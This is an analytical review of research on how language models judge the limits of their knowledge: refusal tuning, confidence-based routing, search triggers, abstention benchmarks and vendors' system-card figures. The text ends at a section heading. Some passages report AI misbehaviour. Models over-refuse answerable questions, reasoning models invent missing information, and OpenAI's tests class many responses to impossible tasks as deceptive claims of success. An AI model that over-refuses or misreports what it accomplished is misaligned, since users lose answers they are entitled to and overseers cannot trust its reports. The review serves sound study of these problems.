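A score of 56.3% on MultiWOZ is modest by the standards of the field. The eight trackers that Ye and colleagues tested in 2021 scored between 55.1% and 73.6% on the same version of the dataset. *Towards LLM-driven Dialogue State Tracking* (2023) reports 46.8% to 62.5% for a language model trained on small samples of the dataset.

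Scores on the earlier MultiWOZ 2.2 are not directly comparable with those on 2.4. The tracker TRADE, for example, scored 46.6% on 2.2 and 55.1% on 2.4. On 2.2, *Confidence Estimation for LLM-Based Dialogue State Tracking* (2024) reports 44.6% for a fine-tuned Llama3-8B. *GEM* (2026) reports 65.2%, against 38.4% for the best language model alone. GEM also uses a router, but it chooses between two specialised models, one that analyses the structure of the conversation and one that processes its text. Specialisation can therefore improve results on this task without a handover from a fast model to a slower one.

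### How much of the gain comes from learning the task?

The main comparison favours EKBM in two ways. Its fast model was trained on the task, while the competing fast models had only instructions and examples in the prompt. The refinement model was also trained on 5,000 examples per dataset, drawn partly from EKBM's unsure predictions, so its training included EKBM's mistakes, which may differ from those of an untuned model.

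Zheng and colleagues partly addressed the first problem by fine-tuning LLaMA3-8B on 1,000 or 10,000 ordinary examples of the task before applying any of the methods. The table gives joint goal accuracy after refinement, first for EKBM and then for token probability.

| Ordinary training examples | MultiWOZ | BiTOD | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 / 24.2 | 65.0 / 24.9 | 28.1 / 9.6 |
| 1,000 | 59.1 / 45.4 | 77.7 / 72.7 | 41.5 / 39.5 |
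| 10,000 | 71.5 / 67.4 | 82.7 / 81.3 | 45.4 / 43.5 |

EKBM stays ahead on all three datasets, but its lead shrinks from 32 points to 4 on MultiWOZ, from 40 to just over 1 on BiTOD, and from 18 to 2 on SGD. Most of the original advantage therefore came from learning the task. EKBM also adds two training stages of its own to the ordinary examples, so better confidence labels do not account for all of the remaining lead. The tables don't show how much results vary between repeated runs, so the smallest gaps could be chance.

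On BiTOD, a model trained on 1,000 ordinary examples and using token probability scored 72.7%, while EKBM without ordinary training scored 65.0%. On SGD, the figures were 39.5% and 28.1%. EKBM used three times as many examples, but its first stage leaves wrong values uncorrected, so the model learns less about the right ones. EKBM scored higher only on MultiWOZ. A developer with annotated conversations should therefore train the fast model on the task first and consider EKBM as an addition.

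With a well-trained base model, EKBM's clearest benefit is that fewer errors go unchecked. After training on 10,000 ordinary examples from MultiWOZ, 2.3% of the values it labelled "sure" were wrong, compared with 4.2% for token probability. This helps a booking system, which acts on those values immediately. On BiTOD, agreement among samples did better, with 2.2% of its sure values wrong, compared with 3.4% for EKBM.

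Zheng and colleagues acknowledge four limits. Refinement takes longer as the number of uncertain predictions grows, a weak refinement model can introduce or pass on errors, and developers have to set α₁ and α₂ by hand for each use. They also tested the method only on dialogue state tracking.

### When slow reasoning spoils a correct answer

Handing over a prediction only makes sense if the slower process is likely to improve it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, measured how often the slower process makes the prediction worse. Their reward model compares two responses directly. It first gives a fast judgement by predicting a single token, A or B. If it is uncertain, the software appends the word "tie" to the prompt, and the same model writes out its reasoning before deciding.

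The system starts the slow process only when it finds two signs of uncertainty: the probabilities of A and B are close together, and too much probability goes to other tokens. On an A100 graphics processor, a fast judgement by the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model took about 0.12 seconds, and a slow one took 27 seconds.

Wu and colleagues ran both processes on every pair of responses in RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models notice subtle differences in content.

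| Fast judgement | Slow judgement correct | Slow judgement wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6,056 | 331 |
| Wrong | 952 | 623 |

Slow reasoning corrected 952 wrong judgements but made 331 correct ones wrong, about one for every three it corrected. On JudgeBench, a harder test, it changed 25.7% of all judgements from wrong to correct and 18.1% from correct to wrong. The JudgeBench figures are less certain because the paper gives two different counts of fixable errors there, 180 and 135.

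These counts suggest when handing over is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that the fast judgement is right, f the chance that slow reasoning fixes a wrong one, and b the chance that it breaks a right one. Handing over raises expected accuracy when (1 − p)f > pb, or

p < f / (f + b)

On RM-Bench, f is 952/1,575, or 60%, and b is 331/6,387, or 5%. The threshold is therefore about 0.92, so the system should keep a fast judgement only if its probability of being right is higher than that. This calculation ignores the time and compute that reasoning takes, and assumes that f and b are the same for easy and hard cases. A weaker slow process would have a smaller f or a larger b, so the system should use it less often.

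The router handed over nearly all the fixable mistakes but protected few of the correct judgements that slow reasoning would spoil. On RM-Bench, it sent on 906 of the 952 fast mistakes that slow reasoning would have fixed. It sent on 64% of all pairs, so sending the same share at random would have caught about 610. The combined system scored 0.34 points below slow reasoning alone, a net loss of about 27 pairs. The router lost 46 pairs by keeping the other fixable mistakes, so it can have saved only about 20 of the 331 correct judgements that slow reasoning spoiled.

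Low confidence suggests that the fast judgement may be wrong, but not whether slow reasoning will do better. The combined system reached 87.9% accuracy, while always choosing the better of the two judgements would have reached 92.2%. The system's main benefit was speed, as it took 35% less time on RM-Bench than reasoning about every pair.

### Repairing only unstable answers

A single model can also do both jobs without any training. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, sampled five answers to each prompt and took the most common one. If the entropy of the answers exceeded a threshold, they asked the model again, told it to reason step by step, and used the new answer instead.

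The experiment used two OpenAI models (GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini) and two Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5). The 130 prompts were a mix of school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and instructions such as writing a sentence without digits, making 520 cases across the four models.

| Policy | Correct | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 80.6% | Not stated |
| Repair unstable answers | 92.3% | 737,865 |
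| Repair every answer | 100% | 951,624 |

Entropy was a useful guide to errors. The five answers disagreed in 99 cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 61 of them. All five agreed in the other 421 cases, and were wrong in 40. The 92.3% accuracy is what one would get by fixing all 61 errors where the answers disagreed and none of the 40 where they agreed.

The perfect score for repairing everything is hard to believe. All four models would have had to answer every multiple-choice question correctly after one request for step-by-step reasoning, though their majority answers had been right only 60% to 82% of the time. Arana and colleagues suggest that averaging in tasks the models find easy raised the total, but an average can reach 100% only if every score in it is 100%. They also acknowledge that the unrepaired answers did not use step-by-step reasoning, so some of the improvement may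 come from that prompt rather than from choosing the right cases to repair.

Selective repair used 22.5% fewer tokens than repairing every answer, but both totals include the five initial samples. Skipping 421 repairs saved 213,759 tokens, or about 508 per repair. At that rate, asking each question once with the step-by-step prompt, without the initial samples, would have used about 264,000 tokens, roughly a third of what selective repair used. Sampling a question five times to decide whether to repair the answer therefore took more tokens than the repair itself. Repeated sampling makes more sense when the next step takes more time or money, such as asking a person.

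### Sending unknown questions to a search engine

When a model lacks a fact, it needs outside information rather than more reasoning. In *KBM*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a Knowledge Boundary Model (KBM) to predict whether a question needs a web search. If KBM classifies a question as known, Qwen2-7B answers it directly. Otherwise, the system searches Google and gives Qwen2-7B the question and the first ten results.

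The training labels come from 30 sampled answers to each question. One version labels a question known if at least about 90% of the answers are correct. The other needs no answer key and uses a certainty score,

C = 1 − H / log₂ k

where H is the entropy of the answers in bits and k is the number of different answers. The threshold is again 0.9, which is stricter than it looks. If 29 answers agree and one differs, H is 0.21 and log₂ 2 is 1, so C is only 0.79. In effect, a question counts as known only if all 30 answers agree.

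The table averages results over 11 English and Chinese datasets. The last column shows the score when the system used search on the same share of questions but chose them at random.

| Policy | Score | Questions searched | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 53.4 | 0% | – |
| Ask Qwen2-7B whether to search | 76.3 | 65.9% | 74.5 |
| KBM, trained on accuracy | 78.8 | 67.5% | 74.7 |
| KBM, trained on certainty | 79.2 | 86.5% | 77.7 |
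| Always search | 79.2 | 100% | – |

The accuracy version avoided about a third of searches and lost 0.4 points. It beat random selection by four points, so it had learned something about which questions Qwen2-7B could answer. Average time per question fell by only 11%, from 2.50 to 2.23 seconds, because the model still had to classify every question.

The benefit depended on the type of question. The accuracy version beat random selection by about nine points on Natural Questions and the Chinese dataset WebQA, but by only 0.6 to 1.4 points on the four multiple-choice datasets.

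Searching can also turn correct answers into wrong ones. On MLEC, a set of Chinese medical exam questions, Qwen2-7B scored 74.3% without searching and 68.4% when it always searched. KBM searched on 30% of the questions and scored 73.3%, so it avoided most of the loss but still did slightly worse than never searching.

KBM also works less well with a model other than the one whose answers it was trained on. On WebQA, the accuracy version searched for 57% of questions. Compared with always searching, Qwen2-72B's score fell only from 91.9% to 91.4%, but Llama3-70B's fell from 90.9% to 77.9%. Llama could answer far fewer of these Chinese questions without searching, so KBM often classified questions as known when Llama couldn't answer them. A developer who changes the answering model may have to sample new answers and retrain KBM.

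## Do the gains hold on other questions and in independent tests?

The papers score their methods differently, so their headline figures can't show whether RLKF works better than C3. But most of the scores can be converted to a common scale by dividing the number of correct answers a method loses by the number of wrong answers it avoids.

### What an avoided error costs

Xu and colleagues also tested RLKF outside mathematics, on TriviaQA, using 20,000 of its questions for training and 11,313 others for testing. Without a system prompt, the Llama 2 chat model gave 58.9 correct and 38.8 wrong answers per 100 questions. After RLKF, it gave 50.1 correct and 18.1 wrong. It therefore gave 8.8 fewer correct answers and 20.7 fewer wrong ones, a loss of 0.43 correct answers for each wrong answer avoided.

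Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a refusal earns nothing and a wrong answer loses L points. RLKF changes the total by 20.7L − 8.8, so it is worth using only if L is above 0.43. The table gives this threshold for all three tests.

| RLKF test | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers avoided | Cost | Cost if refusing at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 36.1 − 31.9 = 4.2 | 59.4 − 11.9 = 47.5 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
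| GSM8K | 24.6 − 17.0 = 7.6 | 73.8 − 40.4 = 33.4 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| TriviaQA | 58.9 − 50.1 = 8.8 | 38.8 − 18.1 = 20.7 | 0.43 | 1.52 |

The last column gives the results for random refusals, which remove correct and wrong answers in the proportion in which the model gives them. Refusing seems to lose fewer correct answers on GSM8K than on TriviaQA, mainly because the model got about three-quarters of the GSM8K questions wrong, so most refusals there would remove an error even if made at random. RLKF's loss of correct answers was under a third of the random figure on TriviaQA and about two-thirds of it on GSM8K.

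How many correct answers RLKF gives up to avoid errors also depends on the baseline. With the cautious system prompt, the untrained model gave 42.4 correct and 36.3 wrong answers on TriviaQA. The RLKF-trained model gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones.

C3 starts from a classifier that already labels most answers "unsure". On Natural Questions, C3 reduced the share of Llama 2 7B's answers labelled "confident" from 21.59% to 14.23%, and the share both labelled "confident" and wrong from 10.87% to 6.47%. If the system withheld every answer labelled "unsure", C3 would withhold another 7.36 answers per 100, of which 4.40 would be wrong and 2.96 correct. That is 0.67 correct answers withheld for each wrong one.

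| C3 on Natural Questions | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers avoided | Cost | Cost if withdrawing confidence at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 2.19 | 4.40 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.96 | 4.40 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.64 | 3.46 | 0.76 | 1.24 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4.44 | 4.69 | 0.95 | 1.39 |

On HotpotQA, C3 loses between 0.47 and 0.82 correct answers for each wrong answer it removes. These figures are not comparable with RLKF's, because C3 searches for errors only among the answers the classifier trusted. It is fairer to compare the classifier and C3 together with a model that answers everything. For Llama 2 7B, correct answers then fall from 26.1% to 7.8% and wrong ones from 73.9% to 6.5%, a loss of 0.27 correct answers per wrong answer removed. Across the four models, this ratio ranges from 0.26 to 0.34, compared with 0.35 to 0.48 for random refusal. The system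 therefore does better than random refusal, but it withholds 70% of Llama 2 7B's correct answers.

The results in R-Tuning's main table can't be converted because Zhang and colleagues report average precision, which ranks all the answers by confidence without withholding any. Their replacement version does refuse questions, and its result for LLaMA-13B on in-domain ParaRel questions can be converted using its answer rate. The converted figure, where lower is better, is 0.06 compared with the pre-trained model and 1.01 compared with ordinary tuning. The second figure is much higher because ordinary tuning taught the model many correct answers that replacement did not.

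EKBM doesn't fit the scale either, since it sends doubtful predictions to a second model instead of withholding them. In *Enhancing LLM Reliability via Explicit Knowledge Boundary Modeling* (2025), Zheng and colleagues also report two special cases of weighted F1. One sets both weights to 0.5. The other sets α₁ to 0 and α₂ to 1, which gives the best score a perfect refinement model could achieve. In both cases, a correct prediction labelled "unsure" still earns credit instead of counting as lost.

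TriviaQA allows a rough comparison with later methods. With CRaFT, Llama 3 8B lost 23.3 correct answers and avoided 22.3 errors, or 1.04 correct answers lost per error avoided. Random refusal would have lost 2.01 per error avoided. With KARL, Llama 3.1 8B lost 3.7 correct answers and avoided 18.5 errors, a ratio of 0.20, compared with 2.64 for random refusal. The groups used different models, prompts and training questions, so small differences between these ratios mean little.

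### R-Tuning in other groups' experiments

Several groups have used R-Tuning as a baseline. In Wei and colleagues' tests without documents, it had a cost of 0.62 on Llama 3.1 8B, slightly worse than random refusal at 0.60. On Qwen2.5 7B, its cost was 0.26, better than random refusal at 0.37. These figures may understate what R-Tuning can do, because researchers who propose a rival method have little reason to tune a baseline carefully.

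*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (September 2025, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026) tests refusal tuning in models that read retrieved documents. Such a model should refuse only if neither its parameters nor the documents supply the answer. The researchers gave Qwen2.5 7B short factual questions in Chinese and sampled 16 answers to each to estimate which questions it could answer without documents. They then asked each question with no documents, with ten irrelevant documents, and with one helpful document among nine irrelevant ones. They chose irrelevant documents that resembled the question, which made them hard to dismiss.

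They trained the replacement form of R-Tuning without documents and compared it with *in-context fine-tuning*, which adds documents to the training prompts. In one version, all the documents were irrelevant, and the model was trained to answer if it knew the fact and to refuse otherwise. In another, the prompts mixed helpful and irrelevant documents, and the model was always trained to give the correct answer.

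The table gives correct answers, wrong answers and refusals per 100 questions, calculated from the published precision and refusal rates. These rates are consistent with a test of 300 questions, so a difference of one point is only three questions.

| Documents in the test | Untuned | R-Tuning | In-context, irrelevant only | In-context, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 / 57.3 / 2.7 | 32.0 / 49.0 / 19.0 | 40.3 / 49.3 / 10.3 | 44.0 / 56.0 / 0 |
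| Ten irrelevant | 10.7 / 53.0 / 36.3 | 8.3 / 20.0 / 71.7 | 33.3 / 24.3 / 42.3 | 43.0 / 57.0 / 0 |
| One helpful, nine irrelevant | 86.3 / 13.7 / 0 | 79.3 / 13.7 / 7.0 | 64.3 / 12.7 / 23.0 | 82.0 / 18.0 / 0 |

Without documents, R-Tuning lost 8.0 correct answers and avoided 8.3 wrong ones. That is 0.96 correct answers lost for each wrong one avoided, worse than the 0.70 for random refusal. The model chose which questions to refuse reasonably well, as 72% of its refusals were on unknown questions, which made up only about half of the test. But it also answered more known questions wrongly after tuning (33.6%, up from 21.7%), so the fine-tuning seems to have made some of its answers worse.

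Given ten irrelevant documents, even the untuned model refused 35.5% of the questions it could answer without them. R-Tuning raised this over-refusal rate to 67.8%, while in-context fine-tuning on irrelevant documents lowered it to 27.0%, tripled the number of correct answers and more than halved the number of wrong ones. R-Tuning's loss of correct answers was only about 0.07 here, but the untuned model gave five wrong answers for every correct one, so it had few correct answers to lose.

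The advantage of in-context fine-tuning disappeared when one document contained the answer. The version trained on irrelevant documents lost 22 correct answers while avoiding one wrong answer, and its over-refusal rate was 17.1%, compared with 6.6% for R-Tuning and zero for the untuned model. Its training prompts had never included a helpful document, so it probably learned to ignore the documents and rely on its parameters. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* likewise attributes the poor results to models ignoring the helpful document and refusing questions they couldn't answer without it.

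In-context fine-tuning on mixed documents eliminated over-refusal, but only because the model never refused anything. The paper's conclusion that in-context fine-tuning eases over-refusal therefore holds only for some versions in some settings. No version did best in all three settings, and a developer can't know in advance whether a search will find a helpful document.

The researchers also measured the model's uncertainty with and without the documents. Their system uses the difference to judge whether the model can already answer correctly without the documents or whether the documents help, and it allows a refusal only if neither seems true. They tested this on the model tuned on irrelevant documents, giving it ten irrelevant documents. Over-refusal fell from 46.2%, when a single uncertainty threshold decided every refusal, to 17.6%. The share of responses that were either correct answers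 or justified refusals rose from 67.3% to 72.9%.

### Untreated models on unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger models, or models trained to reason, learn when to refuse without any special method. It covered 20 models and 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. The main score is recall, the share of questions deserving a refusal on which the model holds back from a definite answer, including by expressing doubt or pointing out missing information. Llama 3.1 8B judged the responses and agreed with human annotators on 88% of a sample.

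Most of these questions have no definite answer as posed. One asks how much medicine to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram, but not the dog's weight. The researchers made similar mathematics and science questions by deleting everything before the final question in existing problems. The benchmark therefore mainly measures whether a model notices a flawed question, not whether it notices a gap in its own knowledge. One dataset, FreshQA, comes closer to measuring the latter, because its questions have answers that changed after the model's training data ended. On that dataset, models that answered more questions correctly tended to be worse at declining to answer when they should.

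Average recall barely changed between Llama 3.1 models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, but training for reasoning lowered it. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary chat models they were built from. The reasoning models' recall was 24% lower on average, and it fell even in mathematics and science, where they are strongest. They often invented the missing information and then solved the problem.

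The researchers also varied how long s1.1 could reason, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Longer reasoning raised accuracy on answerable questions, but recall stayed flat on one set of altered mathematics problems and fell on another. The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to report it.

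Rewards for correct answers may be responsible. Kirichenko's group measured recall in versions of Tülu 3 that its developers had released from successive stages of training. Recall mostly rose during supervised fine-tuning and DPO, except on questions that lacked necessary context. It then fell after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The fall fits the break-even rule for rewards that give nothing for refusing.

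A system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models, without a significant loss of precision. The benchmark used models as their developers released them, so it doesn't test the four methods directly. The models, which include GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are also well out of date, so the 24% figure shouldn't be applied to current assistants. However, the results in *Abstain-R1* from 2026 are consistent with these findings.

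### Would the costs be the same for a larger model?

The RLKF, R-Tuning and C3 papers test only models of at most 13 billion parameters, and Ni and colleagues acknowledge that C3 has not been shown to work on larger ones. AbstentionBench includes much larger models, but none of those had refusal training. Kadavath and colleagues' predictor shows that a 52-billion-parameter model has information about whether it knows an answer, but not how many correct answers would be lost if it refused on that basis.

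Even if a method works equally well on a larger model, its cost will probably rise. Let a be the model's accuracy before training, f the share of its correct answers that the method loses and g the share of its errors that the method avoids. The cost is

a · f / ((1 − a) · g)

On TriviaQA, RLKF lost 15% of the correct answers and avoided 53% of the errors. If a model that gets 90% of questions right lost and avoided the same shares, it would lose 13.4 correct answers per 100 questions and avoid 5.3 wrong ones. That is 2.5 correct answers lost for each error avoided, instead of 0.43. Refusing would then make sense only if a wrong answer did at least 2.5 times as much harm as a correct one did good. A more accurate model therefore needs to refuse more selectively, unless its errors are especially harmful.

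### Longer answers

Nearly all the tests ask for a name, a number or one of several options, and a grader marks the whole answer right or wrong. People also ask assistants for explanations and summaries that contain many claims. If an answer has ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. Refusing whenever an error is likely would discard many correct claims, so the model needs to express doubt about individual claims. EKBM does something similar by labelling each value in a booking separately, but the values are short and the slots are fixed in advance.

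Ni and colleagues provide limited evidence on somewhat longer answers. They asked their four models to explain their reasoning in one or a few sentences before answering. On Natural Questions, average alignment between the classifier's labels and the correctness of the answers fell from 73.5% to 68.6%. They conclude that reasoning may reduce a model's awareness of the limits of its knowledge.

The drop in the classifier's score is misleading, because reasoning also made the models more accurate. Labelling every answer "unsure" would have scored 71.7% without reasoning but only 59.9% with it. The classifier beat those scores by about two points without reasoning and nearly nine with it. This is encouraging, but each answer was still limited to one short fact, and the experiment did not test whether the explanations were true.

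AbstentionBench allowed responses of up to 4,000 tokens and gave credit for answering only part of a question. But its recall score records a single yes or no for each response, so it can't show whether the response expressed doubt about the right claim.

### Questions unlike those in training

Many results come from testing on the same kind of questions used in training. Xu and colleagues trained on questions from all three of RLKF's test sources, and Ni and colleagues trained C3's classifier on questions from the same datasets they used to test it. These tests show that a method works on new questions from the sources used in training, but a deployed assistant also receives questions from other sources.

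Gao and colleagues provide better evidence because they trained on Natural Questions alone and tested KARL on three other datasets. The baseline in this table is the Llama model trained with a reward for correct answers only, which is a stricter comparison than the untrained model.

| KARL test | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers avoided | Cost | Cost if refusing at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
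| Natural Questions (same source) | 13.6 | 27.0 | 0.50 | 1.29 |
| TriviaQA | 8.9 | 14.6 | 0.61 | 3.31 |
| BioASQ | 8.3 | 24.5 | 0.34 | 1.94 |
| ARC-C | 2.4 | 6.7 | 0.36 | 4.68 |

KARL did better relative to random refusal on all three unfamiliar datasets than on questions from the training source. An and Xu trained models on ParaRel, tested them on other datasets, and also found that reinforcement learning worked better than supervised tuning. Supervised methods have a weaker record. CRaFT did not train on Natural Questions, and its cost there was 0.66 for Llama 3 8B, almost the same as the 0.68 for random refusal.

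KARL's test sets all consist of short factual or multiple-choice questions, so they differ more in subject than in the form of the task. The retrieval experiments changed the form by adding documents to the prompt. Qwen2.5 had been trained with R-Tuning on questions without documents, and when the prompt included a helpful document, the tuned model lost seven correct answers per 100 questions and avoided no errors.

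## What do the makers of deployed assistants say they do?

Most of the experiments described so far used small open models that researchers trained themselves. Companies publish little about how they train the assistants they sell. Where Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic discuss hallucination in their technical documents, they do not name R-Tuning, RLKF, C3 or EKBM. But Meta describes a practice very close to refusal tuning, and OpenAI describes rewarding a model for admitting that it can't do a task. A company that describes no method may be using one of these, a similar one or none.

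### Llama 3's knowledge probe

Meta gives the most detailed account, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Its guiding principle is that training after the pre-training stage should teach a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge, which is much the same view that R-Tuning rests on. Meta made its training examples in six steps:

1. Take a passage from the pre-training data.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about the passage.
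3. Sample several answers to the question from Llama 3.
4. Have Llama 3 mark each answer right or wrong, using the passage as the key.
5. Have Llama 3 rate how informative each answer is.
6. If the answers are consistently informative and wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal.

Suppose a passage gives Blaine Willenborg's birthplace as Miami. The table shows how the procedure would treat some invented sets of answers.

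| Sampled answers | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Miami every time | No refusal |
| A different wrong city each time | Refusal |
| New York every time | Refusal |
| "Somewhere in the United States" every time | Probably no refusal, because the answer is uninformative |
| Miami in some samples, New York in others | Probably no refusal, because the errors are not consistent |

This is close to the replacement form of R-Tuning, since the model's own failures determine which questions get a refusal. Taking several samples makes the result less dependent on luck than R-Tuning's single attempt. The passage also serves as an answer key, so Meta could write questions about anything in the pre-training data without paying people to mark the answers. The word "consistently" suggests a lenient rule, like Yang and colleagues' Absolute, which led to fewer refusals than their other rules.

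If the passage is wrong, the procedure would mark correct answers as errors. Meta acknowledges that pre-training data is not always correct, and added a limited set of labelled examples on sensitive topics where false or contradictory statements are common. The procedure is also limited because every question concerns a fact that was in the pre-training data. The model is trained to refuse when it failed to retain such a fact, and has to generalise to facts it never encountered.

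Meta's factuality section does not report the number of samples, a cutoff or a comparison of models trained with and without these examples. Other groups' tests show that many errors remained. Llama 3.1 8B, one of Meta's models, answered over half of Wei and colleagues' factual questions wrongly and refused only about 15% before they trained it further.

Meta also trained Llama 3 to use a search engine for recent events and for facts it needs to look up. To discourage needless searches, the company added easy questions to the training data, answered directly even though the search tool was available. KBM has a similar aim, but its labels depend on what a particular model can answer. Meta took its questions from datasets it considered easy.

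### OpenAI's figures for GPT-5

Developers often release a new model with a *system card*, a document that reports the model's safety tests and some of its abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes results on SimpleQA without web search. It gives the share of questions each model answered correctly and the share it answered wrongly, and the rest are refusals. The table lists each GPT-5 model directly above its older counterpart, if one was tested.

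| Model | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 58% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 54% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 46% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 26% |

Kalai and colleagues used the two mini models as their example when OpenAI announced *Why Language Models Hallucinate* in September 2025. Per 100 questions, the newer model gave two fewer correct answers and 49 fewer wrong ones, so it lost 0.04 correct answers for each error it avoided. If o4-mini had refused questions at random, it would have lost 0.32 correct answers for each error avoided. A company can therefore sell a model that refuses half the questions on a hard test with almost no loss of accuracy, at least compared with a model that got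 three-quarters of them wrong.

This is also the most favourable comparison in the table. From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, the larger reasoning models, the rate of wrong answers fell by only six percentage points, and gpt-5-thinking still answered 95% of the questions. Even gpt-5-thinking-mini gave more wrong answers than correct ones, so if each correct answer added a point and each wrong answer subtracted one, it would have scored higher by refusing every question.

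Kalai and colleagues argue that it can be easier for a small model to recognise its limits. A model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to estimate whether its answer is likely to be right. This might help explain why the smaller GPT-5 models refused so much more than the large one. But size can't be the whole explanation, because o4-mini was also small and refused almost nothing.

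OpenAI explains less about how it produced these changes. It trained the GPT-5 models to browse effectively and to hallucinate less when relying on their own knowledge, but it describes no labels, rewards or thresholds for the second aim. Kalai and colleagues also cite OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published account of how its models should behave, which ranks expressing uncertainty above giving confident information that may be wrong. Several quite different training methods could serve that goal.

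Longer answers improved much more. On prompts typical of ChatGPT use, with browsing switched on, the share of factual claims containing an error was 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3. On public sets of questions that call for detailed answers, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, whether or not it could browse. The improvement may be larger than on SimpleQA because a model writing several paragraphs can leave out a doubtful claim and still give a useful answer, while the answer to a SimpleQA question is a single fact. OpenAI does not separate claims the model left out from claims it got right, so its figures can't test this explanation. A language model identified the errors in the ChatGPT responses, and people checking its judgements agreed with 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch errors that people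 had missed.

### Rewards for admitting failure

OpenAI says it gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't finish them. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle such as missing network access. In others, OpenAI disabled the tools the model needed, or removed something essential from the request, such as the image a user was asking about.

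This resembles the reward in *Abstain-R1* for identifying flawed problems. The image is missing whichever model is being trained, so the developer can assign the reward without finding out what the model knows, and it therefore isn't knowledge feedback. The table gives the share of responses that OpenAI classed as deceptive, except in the last row, which gives recall on AbstentionBench (higher is better).

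| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about charts, with the images removed | 87% | 9% |
| AbstentionBench recall | 44% | 53% |

The improvement was between 30 and 78 points on the first three tests, which closely match the situations used in training. On AbstentionBench, which covers many other kinds of unanswerable question, recall rose by nine points. The reward seems to have taught the model mostly about the kinds of failure it was trained on.

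### Routing by difficulty

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT as two models and a router that chooses between them. The fast model, gpt-5-main, answers most questions, and gpt-5-thinking reasons at length about harder ones. The router chooses quickly, based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trains it on signals including how often people prefer each model's responses, when users switch models by hand, and whether answers are correct.

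In EKBM, the fast model hands a question over when its confidence is low. OpenAI does not list the fast model's confidence among the factors its router uses. How hard a question looks often doesn't match how confident a model is in its answer. Asking for Adam Kalai's birthday is a short, simple question, so a router that chooses based on complexity might well send it to the fast model, which might guess. A long algebra problem looks hard, but a model's confidence in its answer may still be justified.

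Training the router on correctness could narrow this gap. If the fast model often gets the birthdays of obscure people wrong, the router could learn to send such questions to the other model, even without measuring the fast model's confidence on each question. This helps only if the other model answers them better. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking answered nine more questions per 100 correctly than gpt-5-main, but still got 40 wrong. When neither model has stored the fact, the router's judgement about tools, which include web search, is probably the most relevant part.

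In August 2025 OpenAI planned to merge the fast and slow abilities into a single model "in the near future". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares test results for a later model at different reasoning settings, from very low latency to maximum effort. Difficulty and doubt remain distinct even when one model can answer both quickly and slowly. A person or program choosing a reasoning setting decides how long the model should think, but a model can think for a long time without noticing that it lacks a fact.

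Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes a different kind of router. Classifiers watch for dangerous requests and can block a conversation or hand it to a less capable model. In its tests, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 for blocked cybersecurity requests and Claude Opus 5 for blocked requests about biology or AI research. This handover is closer to a safety refusal than to a way of handling uncertainty, because it would make little sense to send a factual question to a weaker model when the first model is unsure of the answer.

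### Two meanings of "hallucination rate"

By 2026 several companies reported how their models performed on AA-Omniscience or similar tests, which ask factual questions without access to the web and count refusals separately. The figures are easy to misread. In the GPT-5 results, OpenAI's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions. Artificial Analysis, the testing company behind AA-Omniscience, divides wrong answers by all the responses that were not correct. With c correct answers, w wrong ones and n refusals, the two rates are

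w / (c + w + n) and w / (w + n)

The second formula measures what a model does when it fails to give the right answer. It gives the following rates for the SimpleQA results above.

| Model | Share of all questions | Share of responses that were not correct |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 40% | 89% |
| o3 | 46% | 100% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 26% | 33% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 31% | 35% |

gpt-5-thinking looks far worse than gpt-5-thinking-nano by the second measure, although it answered five times as many questions correctly. Either rate, like truthfulness, should be read alongside accuracy.

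### Anthropic's models answer more often

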